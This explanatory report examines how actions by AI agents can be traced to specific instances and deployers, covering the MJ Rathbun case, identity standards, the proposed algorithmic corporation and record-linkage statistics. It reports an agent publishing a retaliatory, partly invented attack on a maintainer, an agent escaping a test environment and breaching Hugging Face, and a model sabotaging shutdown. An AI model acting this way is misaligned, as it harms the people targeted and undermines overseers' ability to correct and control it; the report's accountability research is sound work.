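# Attributing actions to specific AI agent instances across platforms and logs

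## What has to be connected when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it act through tools, websites and accounts. It can send messages, write and run code or publish a web page, and can continue for days with little human attention. Attribution means tracing an observed action to a specific running agent, its deployer or a legal person. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and controls its accounts.

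Attributing an action to an AI agent resembles the older problem of finding the person behind an anonymous account. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) say they are the first to define agent attribution as a distinct security problem, but they point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Agents use the same accounts and networks as people and leave much the same traces. However, different organisations hold those traces, and one organisation's records seldom contain anything that would lead an investigator to the corresponding entry in another's. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis" because current authentication and logging practices assume that an identifiable human carries out each action online.

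### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. It used an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers keep and review their code. Willison (2026) noted that the submission was clearly AI-generated and that the profile carried the crab and lobster emoji favoured by users of OpenClaw. OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, was then about two weeks old. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, so a maintainer closed the request. Press coverage collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) puts the rejection on a Tuesday, which was 10 February.

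The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking the maintainer by name. The agent had looked through his past contributions, and in the post it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and invented some details. The post's web address contains the date 11 February. The agent linked to the post under the closed request, later published an apology, and continued submitting code to other projects.

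In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, posted on 12 February, the maintainer, Shambaugh, asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He wrote that this person was in theory responsible for what the agent did, but that in practice it was "impossible" to find out whose computer it ran on. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no proof of identity, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents, required only an unverified X account. Days later, Shambaugh reported in a second post that nobody had claimed the agent.

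Shambaugh did have GitHub's public history of the account, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract. In a third post, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

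The agent's 59-hour stretch of activity is good evidence that no one was operating it by hand the whole time, since nobody sits at a keyboard that long, but it is weaker evidence about the attack itself. Shambaugh, the maintainer, told Weiss (2026) in March, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the attack took one or two of those hours, and he conceded that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. The activity record also didn't help much in locating anyone. The hours at which an anonymous person is active often hint at their time zone, so Shambaugh plotted the agent's hours, but so much of its activity was replies to other people that the plot seemed to reflect when American users were online.

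He also asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key in a message and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. A stranger could email him claiming to run MJ Rathbun, but posting the key requires some control over the agent's accounts. Because the test requires no name, claimants could remain anonymous, as his appeal allowed, but it also establishes only control. Someone who had taken over the account would pass too.

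Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously. According to the statement, which Shambaugh published, the agent was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. It had its own accounts and ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the deployer's own files. The deployer claimed to have given it little beyond replies of five to ten words, and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. They had also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing.

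The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so its writer could publish there. The key would have shown much the same thing. Shambaugh still described the deployer as "anonymous and unverifiable". He had no activity logs beyond GitHub's, and he acknowledged that the whole statement, including the configuration file published with it, might be made up. He had found some clues to the deployer's location and demographic but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database still lists an "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and an unknown language model.

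### From the action to a legal person

An investigator would have to connect five things, all present in this case: the action (the post), the account on the service where it happened (crabby-rathbun), the agent instance, the deployer, and a legal person whom a court could name. An agent instance is one running agent, as distinct from its model, product name or copies, although people draw its boundaries in different places.

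The deployer, which Shambaugh and Chocron et al. both call the operator, is never the agent itself, even if the agent says it is. In a later comment, the agent MJ Rathbun said that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", meaning itself, had deployed it. Shambaugh judged the comment confused and gave it little weight. The principal is the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer and principal are often the same, but when a contractor runs an agent for a client, the contractor is the deployer and the client is the principal.

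Most of the evidence is in logs, the timestamped records a computer system keeps of events as they happen. The service's log records what each account did. The model provider, the company that hosts the AI model and charges a customer account for its use, keeps another log. Each time an agent needs the model to decide or write something, its software sends the provider a request, called a model call, and the provider groups related calls into a session.

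| Step | Record that would establish it | Who holds the record | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to account | Activity log | The service | GitHub's history shows what crabby-rathbun did |
| Account to agent instance | Records of the running software, and its model calls | The deployer; the model provider for the calls | Only the deployer's own description is public |
| Agent instance to deployer | Customer accounts for the model and for any rented computer | The model provider; the hosting company | Several providers, which the deployer did not name publicly |
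| Deployer to legal person | Email, payment and identity records | Email and payment companies, which usually release them only under legal process | Still unknown |

Neither the affected service nor the model provider can link the top row of this table to the bottom row on its own. According to Chocron and colleagues, the service has the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the model provider, the session or the customer. In their model of the problem, the provider's log records the input, output, time, session and customer account for every call, but not what the agent's software did next. A provider might well have the full text of the attack on the maintainer in its log and no indication that anyone published it, or where. To find the session, its staff would need an outside report with enough detail to distinguish it from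 the many others running at the same moment.

Only the deployer could lay out the whole chain from its own records. It also has the most to lose by doing so, and outsiders have trouble checking what it discloses.

An agent's actions can be hard to attribute even when the organisations involved are willing to help. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began reconstructing what the agent had done, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that it should contact OpenAI, and the companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agent only when their investigations met. Each company held part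 of the evidence and already had staff working on the incident, whereas a volunteer maintainer has much less to work with.

Finding the person behind MJ Rathbun was more or less "impossible" for a private individual, but there is a route with a court's help. The maintainer told Weiss a month later that one could subpoena GitHub for the email address behind the account, subpoena Google for whatever lies behind that address, and then "maybe you track them down". This would link the account to a person without identifying the agent instance. That is enough if one person opened the account and ran one agent through it. But if several agents share the account, or the person who registered it has handed it to someone else, the subpoenas yield the registrant's name without establishing which agent acted or who was running it.

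Chocron and colleagues likewise think that existing methods are good enough for a single incident. They worry about volume, because every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, with separate permissions and delays. They draw an analogy with software security, where reports of newly found vulnerabilities rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US agency that analyses these reports processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog kept growing. The analogy is reasonable, but these figures don't count harmful agent incidents, and it is unknown how soon investigators will face a comparable volume.

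The deployer's habit of switching models makes the provider's part of the evidence harder to use, because investigators have to know which company to ask. Each company would still have records of the calls it served, filed under a customer account, and one call that certainly belonged to the attack could be enough to identify that account. If an agent's model runs entirely on the deployer's own hardware, no outside company logs its calls, and Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their scope. By Shambaugh's account, the OpenClaw agents of early 2026 used a mix of commercial and open-source models, so both situations arise in practice.

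### Matches and links

To join the records, an investigator has to decide which pairs concern the same agent. For example, one pair might be GitHub's record that crabby-rathbun published the attack and an entry in a provider's log in which a model produced the text. A pair is a match if both records concern the same agent, whether or not anyone has noticed, and a link if an investigator declares it a match. A false link is a link that is not a match, and a missed link is a match that nobody declared.

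Both errors would have been easy to make here. Suppose that a provider had searched its log a week later for sentences from the attack. By then the story had spread widely, and Shambaugh himself had been asking various chatbots to research it, so a search might well have turned up readers, reporters and the victim. Declaring any of them to be the source would be a false link. The time and the direction of the text help to separate them, because the author's session would have the sentences as model output before publication, whereas a reader's would have them as input afterwards. A missed link could arise just as simply, if the request went to one company while the deployer had been using another that night, or if the provider had already deleted the entries. (One proposed remedy is to plant a distinctive signal, a canary, in material that the agent will read, so that the provider has something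 unusual to search for.)

A false link puts suspicion on a customer who had nothing to do with the attack, while a missed link leaves the victim with a documented harm and no one to complain to, as happened to Shambaugh in the first week.

A correct link may also fail to identify a person. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution in one place as finding the operator who deployed the agent and in another as finding the account behind the model calls. Their search of a provider's log finds only the account. Investigators need further records to establish whether the operator is the person who opened the account, that person's employer or someone using stolen credentials.

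### Whether an AI acted, and who is liable

Much of the public argument over MJ Rathbun was about whether an AI had really done it. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that a person could easily prompt a bot to behave that way while staying in full control. Shambaugh eventually estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. His evidence included the apostrophes, which were curly in the deployer's statement, as a word processor would make them, and straight in the agent's posts. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and the estimates are his alone, though he lists evidence both for and against the explanation he favours.

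The chain ends with the same unidentified person whether the agent acted alone, the deployer directed the attack, or no agent existed. If no agent existed, the chain is shorter because it runs directly from the account to a human. If the deployer directed the attack, the chain has the same steps as if the agent had acted alone, and only the deployer's degree of blame changes. The deployer's coming forward did not settle how autonomous the agent had been, because the deployer was the main witness on that point.

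Legal responsibility is a separate matter. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop treated it as its own theme and held that builders, integrators, platforms and users must share it. When Weiss asked Shambaugh about guardrails, he raised the question of where responsibility lies and saw no strong answer yet. In his own case, Shambaugh was calling the post defamatory in February, but by March he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous because the untrue parts were not materially defaming. On that view, a court could identify the deployer and still not find them liable for libel.

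## What counts as one agent instance

An investigator needs a rule for what makes two records concern the same agent. The question rarely arises with people, because each person has one body, but an agent has no body and its parts can change separately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes three of these parts: the model, which plans; the harness, software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results; and the scaffold, which adds tools and memory. Thousands of agents can run on identical parts, and a deployer can replace every part of a single agent while it works.

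### A user and a history

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text a model uses to produce its next output, such as its instructions and the conversation so far. With a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. Asking the chatbot to regenerate a reply creates a new instance, because the conversation now has two versions that can develop differently.

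This boundary groups everything that could have affected an agent's behaviour. Two sessions with the same model may go differently because their users gave different instructions, because an attacker hijacked one of them, or because one malfunctioned. One session does not affect another unless the two interact or both change something outside themselves, such as the same user's bank account.

A context window is a less useful boundary for an agent that runs for days, since such agents usually keep notes in files and read them back later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their short definition ignores memory, and their appendix gives a more general one, in which an instance corresponds to an initial user and an interaction history. The user can be a person, a group or other software. Under this definition, an agent that starts a fresh context window and reads its old notes can still be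 the same instance, because its history continues.

Copying an instance's history creates a branch, and they count each branch as a separate instance because each can continue independently. They treat merging similarly. If a program makes two users' instances debate each other and returns a joint answer, the combination is a third instance, since both users could continue using their original instances. A new instance's identifier could link to those of its ancestors. These links would make the exact boundary between instances matter much less, because an investigator would have the same information even if a copy were defined to include everything that happened before the copying.

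### Software or running copy

Engineers who write login standards for the internet face a similar choice. OAuth is a standard that lets an application, or client, act on a person's account without learning the password. Each client has an identifier. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes using a web address that leads to a description of the client. One identifier per application is enough when every copy of the application behaves alike. But a company that runs agents may register one client identifier and operate many agents under it. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that a website then receives only the company's identifier and cannot tell one agent from another.

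In November 2026, two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers at a joint session in San Francisco. One group maintains OAuth, and the other, WIMSE, works on identities for running software. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that engineers had not always been precise about whether they meant a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task. A service dealing with the sub-agent may need only proof of permission, which it may be able to check without knowing who granted it.

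Minutes of a September 2025 OAuth meeting (IETF, 2025) describe one participant using a long-lived cryptographic key in place of a client identifier. Another participant asked how this could work for systems that need a stable identifier but also have to replace their keys. McGuinness's July 2026 draft proposes a separate identifier for each agent instance that stays the same when the key changes. The company running the agents would typically issue it.

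McGuinness defines an agent instance as a specific agent session, task execution or runtime. One task may take several sessions, so the company issuing the identifiers would still have to choose which of these to count as an instance. The draft is one individual's proposal, and Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion in the working group does not turn a proposal into a standard.

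### Five hard cases

The most useful boundary for an agent instance depends on what someone wants to do after a harm. A recall withdraws or repairs every copy of a defective product. Revocation cancels the permission an agent acts under. An investigation reconstructs what happened, and compensation requires a legal person who can pay.

| Case | Recall | Revocation | Investigation | Compensation |
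|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent spawns seventeen copies | Model or software version, if the copies share a fault | One copy, if it has its own credential; otherwise the account | Each copy, with a record of what created it | Deployer |
| The model changes midway | The model in use when the harm occurred | The instance, whichever model it now uses | The whole run, across both models | Deployer |
| An agent edits its own instructions | The software, if it allows harmful edits | The instance | The instance at a particular time | Deployer |
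| Two agents share an account | Model or software of the agent that acted | The account, which stops both | The instance | Deployer of the agent that acted |
| A sub-agent no longer exists | Model or software version it used | The parent agent | The sub-agent, from surviving records | Deployer of the parent agent |

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. An agent offers to speed up a home internet connection, then creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The logs contain an approval from "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims that agent, and some of the others no longer exist.

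The original and its copies count as eighteen instances under Chan and colleagues' definition. The count is the same if the copies started without the original's history, because the original would then be the initial user of each. The model provider's log might contain eighteen overlapping series of calls under one customer account, while the contractor would see traffic from one home. The build number would help with a recall but would not identify the copy that approved the connection, since every copy of that build could give the same number.

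The deployer of MJ Rathbun described switching the agent between several companies' models. At each switch, one provider's log would stop and another's would begin, perhaps with a long summary of earlier work as input, but GitHub's records would show no break. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) considers whether an agent whose model changes would "migrate or die". It concludes that the agent migrates, because continuity lies in identity, memory and executable code, whereas the model and harness are replaceable. The instance also keeps its identifier under McGuinness's draft, but the issuer must supply a new description before the agent can obtain further permissions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes a fingerprint of the model part of the agent's identity. It treats a covert swap as tampering, since an agent could earn a good reputation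 with one model and continue with a malicious one.

A log can serve both views by recording the continuous run and, for each action, the model in use. McGuinness's description names only the main model, but an agent may send individual requests to other models, so the providers' call records would have to identify those. An agent's own account of who it is would not prove that two runs belong to the same party, because two strangers could give their agents the same name and instructions. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents keep to a declared identity when the model varies, and explicitly distinguishes that behaviour from such proof.

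An agent that edits its own instruction file keeps its user and its history, so it remains one instance, though it may behave differently afterwards. The edit would not be visible to the affected service. If the harness sends the file to the model with each call, the provider's log would contain the old wording in earlier calls and the new wording in later ones, which would roughly date the change. On the deployer's computer, the old wording survives only if something saved it. An identifier for an instance between two points in time, which Chan and colleagues mention as a future possibility, would help in such cases. Recalling the model would do little good if the harmful wording exists in only one agent's file.

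When two agents share an account, the service's log shows one actor. The model provider may have separate sessions for them, but someone still has to match each action to a session. Which agent acted affects compensation only when the two have different deployers. Giving each agent its own identifier would help only if the issuer assigns identifiers carefully. McGuinness warns that one identifier for a pool of agents hides the differences between them, and that reassigning an old identifier to a new agent destroys attribution.

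A sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes, but records of its actions remain in the service's log, and records of its model calls in any provider's log, until somebody deletes them. Revoking its permission afterwards achieves little, because the parent agent can create another. Under McGuinness's draft, a sub-agent's credentials would include an entry for the agent that created it, so a misbehaving agent could not avoid identification by creating others. This works only in the part of the delegation chain where the companies involved follow the draft.

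### Thin and thick identity

In all five cases, compensation leads back to a deployer, or to the principal for whom the deployer acts. Arbel and colleagues call this connection between an AI's action and a human principal thin identity. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by dividing them into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals. A thick agent need not be a single instance, since eighteen instances that share all their goals might count as one agent.

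Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both kinds. Their case against relying on thin identity alone has four premises:

1. Human principals cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. An agent's goals come from its training, its instructions and its surroundings, which no user fully controls, and checking every decision would cancel out the benefit of having an agent.
2. Holding a principal liable deters little if the principal could not reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a murderous Wal-Mart employee under a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart. The employee knows the plan and can abandon it at no cost, whereas Wal-Mart may have no warning.
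3. AI agents can respond to penalties. They pursue goals and change course when a route becomes expensive, so the prospect of losing money or computing power should affect what they do, conscious or not.
4. A penalty works only if it obstructs the goals of the agent that misbehaved.

The law therefore has to divide AIs in a way that matches their goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences and pass her own assets to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should then treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

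The second premise overlooks that principals do control whether to run an agent at all and what to use it for. A deployer who must pay even for unforeseeable harm has a reason to run fewer agents or give them safer work. The third premise needs more evidence. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected legal payoffs change. That suggests models can take a known penalty into account, but it does not show that a possible lawsuit months later would deter a copy that exists for twenty minutes.

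It is also hard to find out which AIs share goals. Copies can work in swarms, agents built on different models can cooperate, and an agent can change piece by piece. AIs that behave similarly may have different goals, and researchers cannot yet determine a model's goals from its internal workings. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that had resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that the self-interest of at least some models extends to their copies. The result is consistent with that inference, but a change in response to one sentence of a prompt is weak evidence of a stable goal.

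### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form meant to make AIs sort themselves into groups with shared goals, rather than try to identify those groups from outside. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a legal person that AIs run and identified humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold its master cryptographic key and could grant limited permissions to other AIs. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another might be allowed to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, and would not recognise any smaller AI unit.

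A public registry would provide thin identity by linking the A-corp to its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could hold an owner liable for more if the owner had underfunded the A-corp, used it to mask fraud or ordered the wrongdoing.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's control of resources. An AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold the money to buy it. A manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would have reason to be selective. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of a model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might at first let the other only compare the prices of cars to the airport. Managers will sometimes choose badly, and their A-corps will run out of money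 and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

An A-corp would remain the same entity through copying, a change of model or the end of a sub-agent, so it would be clear whom to sue and whose assets to seize. An investigator would still have to determine which model needs a recall, and go through the record of permissions to find out which AI acted.

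Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, partly because accident victims never chose to deal with the agent that harmed them. They would eventually require agents to present A-corp credentials for significant public actions, and businesses to check them. The matplotlib maintainer was such a victim, but the rule would have helped him only if GitHub had recognised crabby-rathbun as an agent's account and demanded credentials. People acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent that passed as a person would avoid them too.

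### Whether only people and companies need identifying

Arbel and colleagues say their proposal assumes only that agents act in ways that tend to bring about certain results and adjust when conditions change. This answers the philosophical objection that the proposal credits software with desires and fears, but it makes the scheme depend even more on how agents actually respond to penalties.

An AI might also behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful, and then turn on people. Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI with hostile goals would seek resources anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They add that an AI has less reason to go rogue if it can gain resources lawfully, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they profit from. They concede that this cannot solve the whole problem. Another objection is that A-corps could come to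 control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

Limited liability is a more immediate problem for victims. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to avoid A-corps that could not pay for the damage they might cause. But a stranger harmed by an A-corp never chose to deal with it, as their own case for a legal mandate recognises, and might win a judgment against an A-corp with almost no assets. They say they are not dogmatic about limited liability and that the law could make owners fully liable if experience showed the need.

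Arbel and colleagues discuss other legal scholars who reject identifying AIs as actors in their own right. Balkin holds that the law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI cause benefits or injuries. Desai and Riedl would leave responsibility with people and with the firms that deploy agents, arguing that existing technical and commercial arrangements constrain much bad behaviour. LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mostly for crime. Herbosch argues that agents are too limited and too reliant on human consultation for legal personhood to have much appeal. Arbel and colleagues think Herbosch's description of agents already feels dated. The MJ Rathbun case supports them if the deployer told the truth about how little guidance the agent received.

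Some engineers are sceptical for a different reason. According to the minutes of a June WIMSE meeting (IETF, 2026), the argument for one draft was that agents are ordinary running software and existing identity standards cover most of what they need.

Identifying only people and companies is enough for compensation, and it avoids guessing at an AI's goals. But it still requires records that distinguish one running agent from another. If agents belonging to two companies share an account, a court has to know which agent acted before it can decide which company should pay. An instance identifier or a good log can show which one acted without anyone deciding whether the agent has goals.

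## Linking two records by probability

When no identifier for an agent appears in both logs, an investigator has to compare other details the logs share, such as times and wording. Any one of these details is weak evidence, because many unrelated sessions will agree on it by chance. Statisticians have long had the same problem joining files about people without a shared identity number, and they call this work record linkage. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) traces the first computer-based solution to Newcombe and colleagues, who in 1959 linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Names, initials and birthplaces were each unreliable alone, but together they were enough to find about 98.3% of the matches, and only about 0.7% of the links were false.

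Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter turned this approach into a formal theory. Sadinle (2016) writes in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* that most statistical linkage techniques derive from their paper, and lists systems at the US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada that use some version of the theory.

### Weights for agreement and disagreement

The Fellegi-Sunter model takes one record from each file and compares them field by field. If one record is a harmful post and the other is a session in a model provider's log, the fields might be the time, the network region, the tools in use and the text. In the simplest version, each field either agrees or disagrees.

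The model needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the records match. It is below 1 because records contain errors and gaps. For example, an agent's software might shorten the model's text before posting it.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records do not match, which is to say by coincidence.

*Analysis of Linked Files* (Kamat and Gutman, 2024) relates *m* to a field's reliability and *u* to its power to discriminate. Unreliable fields tend to cause missed links, and fields that discriminate poorly tend to cause false links.

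Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*. The weight of the agreement is log2(*m*/*u*), so each unit of weight doubles the odds. Disagreement multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), and its weight, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is normally negative. The total weight of a pair is the sum of its field weights, provided that the fields are independent once we know whether the records match, so that agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another.

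The comparison can also be finer than yes or no. Sadinle divides the similarity of two names into four levels, from no disagreement to extreme disagreement, and each level has its own *m* and *u*. An investigator could grade the similarity of two texts in the same way. Fellegi and Sunter also gave more weight to agreement on rare values. Two records that agree on the name Xander are more likely to match than two that agree on John, and agreement on an unusual set of tools would likewise be stronger evidence than agreement on a popular one.

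### One harmful post and a million sessions

Suppose a provider compares a harmful post with 1,000,000 sessions in its log, exactly one of which produced it. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.95 | 0.001 | 9.9 | −4.3 |
| Network region | 0.9 | 0.02 | 5.5 | −3.3 |
| Tool signature (the combination of tools and software an agent appears to use) | 0.98 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −5.1 |
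| Text similarity | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 10.6 | −2.3 |

Before any comparison, the odds that a given session is the right one are 1 to 999,999. If the session agrees on time, region and tool signature, the odds are multiplied by 950, 45 and about 3.3, or roughly 140,000 in total. The probability that it is the right session is then still only about 12%.

Counting the candidates gives the same answer. Each unrelated session has a probability of 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.3 of agreeing on all three fields, so the investigator should expect about 6 false candidates from the 999,999 unrelated sessions. The true session agrees on all three with a probability of 0.84, so it will usually be a candidate too.

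If the text also agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 1,600, which raises the probability from 12% to about 99.6%, and the expected number of false candidates falls from 6 to 0.003. If it disagrees, the probability falls to under 3%.

Agreement on the tool signature is only weak evidence for a match, because three in ten unrelated sessions share it. But disagreement on it is the strongest evidence against a match of any field in the table, which makes the signature useful mainly for ruling out wrong sessions.

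The general formula, which Binette and Steorts derive from Bayes' rule, is:

probability of a match = 1 / (1 + (*u*/*m*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*)

Here *m* and *u* are the probabilities of the whole pattern of agreement, and *p* is the share of all pairs that match. In the example *p* is one in a million.

This value of *p* assumes that the log contains the right session. A provider could not have assumed this in the case of MJ Rathbun, whose deployer claimed to have switched between several companies' models. If there were only a one in ten chance that the provider had served the request, agreement on all four fields would give a probability of about 96% instead of 99.6%.

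### Two thresholds and a theorem

The model links a pair whose weight is above an upper threshold and rejects a pair whose weight is below a lower one. A person reviews the pairs in between.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that, among all rules that keep to two fixed error rates, this one sends the smallest share of pairs to human review. The two rates, which the investigator sets first, are the probability of linking a pair that does not match and the probability of rejecting a pair that does. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (Račinskij, Smith and van der Heijden, 2019) summarizes how to find the thresholds. The investigator lists every possible pattern of agreement from highest to lowest *m*/*u*. They accept patterns from the top until the combined *u* of those accepted reaches the permitted rate of false links, and reject patterns from the bottom until the combined *m* of those rejected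 reaches the permitted rate of missed links.

In the invented example, four fields give 16 patterns of agreement and disagreement. Suppose the upper threshold is 25 and the lower is 14. Only agreement on all four fields, with a weight of 27.7, leads to an automatic link. Three patterns go to a reviewer: disagreement on the tool signature alone (20.9), on the region alone (19.0) and on the text alone (14.8). The true session has a 67% chance of being linked automatically, 26% of going to the reviewer and 7% of being rejected. The reviewer would also see about six false candidates, nearly all of which agree on everything except the text. Raising the lower threshold to 15 would remove almost all of these false candidates, but the chance of rejecting the true session would rise to 24%.

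Kamat and Gutman describe the choice of thresholds as subjective. The theorem does not help with this choice, because the acceptable error rates depend on what will happen to the person the link identifies.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the investigator knows the probability of every pattern among matches and among non-matches. The theorem does not strictly require the fields to be independent, but almost everyone assumes they are, because estimating one *m* and one *u* per field is much easier than estimating a probability for every combination.

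The other assumption is that a pair's own pattern of agreement is enough to decide whether to link it. Sadinle points out that this fails whenever a record can match at most one other. If only one session can have written a post, but two sessions score above the upper threshold, the rule links both, and at least one link must be false. A common remedy, which Jaro proposed in 1989, is to choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total weight before applying the thresholds. But if two candidates tie, that method picks one arbitrarily. Sadinle's alternative estimates all the pairings together and can leave a record undecided, which is surely better when the result may be an accusation.

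### Why false links grow with the number of sessions

The expected number of false candidates is the number of unrelated sessions multiplied by the probability that any given one agrees with the record by chance. A larger log therefore tends to produce more false candidates, even though the true session matches just as well.

| Sessions compared | False candidates, three fields | Probability of a match, three fields | False candidates, four fields | Probability of a match, four fields |
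|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 93% | 0.00003 | 99.996% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 12% | 0.003 | 99.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 60 | 1.4% | 0.03 | 96% |
| 100,000,000 | 600 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 69% |

Agreement on time, region and tool signature that is good evidence among ten thousand sessions is nearly worthless among a hundred million, because every tenfold increase in the number of sessions cancels 3.3 units of weight. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues, 2019) treats linkage as viable only if the fields carry more information as the population grows, so that the expected number of false candidates per record stays below a fixed limit.

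Looking only at sessions that were active at the right moment does not make the link more probable. In the example, this would cut the million sessions to about a thousand, but all of them would agree on time, so time could no longer count as evidence. Agreement on region and tool signature would still give a probability of about 12%. Using time both to select the sessions and in the weight would count it twice and make the link look far stronger than it is.

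The expected number of false candidates also grows with the number of harmful actions investigated. A provider that investigated 1,000 posts in this way should expect about three false candidates in total if it used all four fields, and about 6,000 if it used three.

Experiments with people's accounts show a similar effect. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew the correct matches because these people had put their LinkedIn addresses in their forum profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. One language model summarised what each user had revealed about themselves. A numerical measure of similarity then selected 100 candidates for each LinkedIn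 profile, and further models chose the best candidate or abstained.

Recall is the share of matches that the method links, and precision is the share of its links that are correct. With the most careful reasoning, recall was 54% at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision. An older statistical method had 0.1% recall at both levels. When Lermen and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. With the similarity measure alone, it fell from 48% to 27%. The better method loses less recall because it uses more of the information in the text. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% recall among a million candidates, well beyond the range they tested.

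Every LinkedIn profile in this test had a match. When many records have no match, a method can also err by naming someone for one of them. Lermen and colleagues estimated how often this happened in a separate experiment with Reddit users. They calculated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision, though it would have to abstain on nearly every profile.

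### When agents resemble one another

The 99.6% in the example depends on the fields being independent. Suppose many agents run on the same schedule because they use the same popular product. Time might agree for only 0.1% of unrelated sessions overall. But unrelated sessions with the right region, tools and wording would mostly belong to that product, and time might agree for 2% of them. The correct *u* for time, given that everything else agrees, is then 0.02. The expected number of false candidates rises from 0.003 to 0.06, and the probability of a match falls from 99.6% to about 92%.

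The weight for similar text could be too high in the same way. If 1% of unrelated sessions with the right region and tools produced similar text, instead of 0.05%, the probability would fall further, to about 36%. The weights would still add up to 27.7, so an investigator who relied on them would still report 99.6%.

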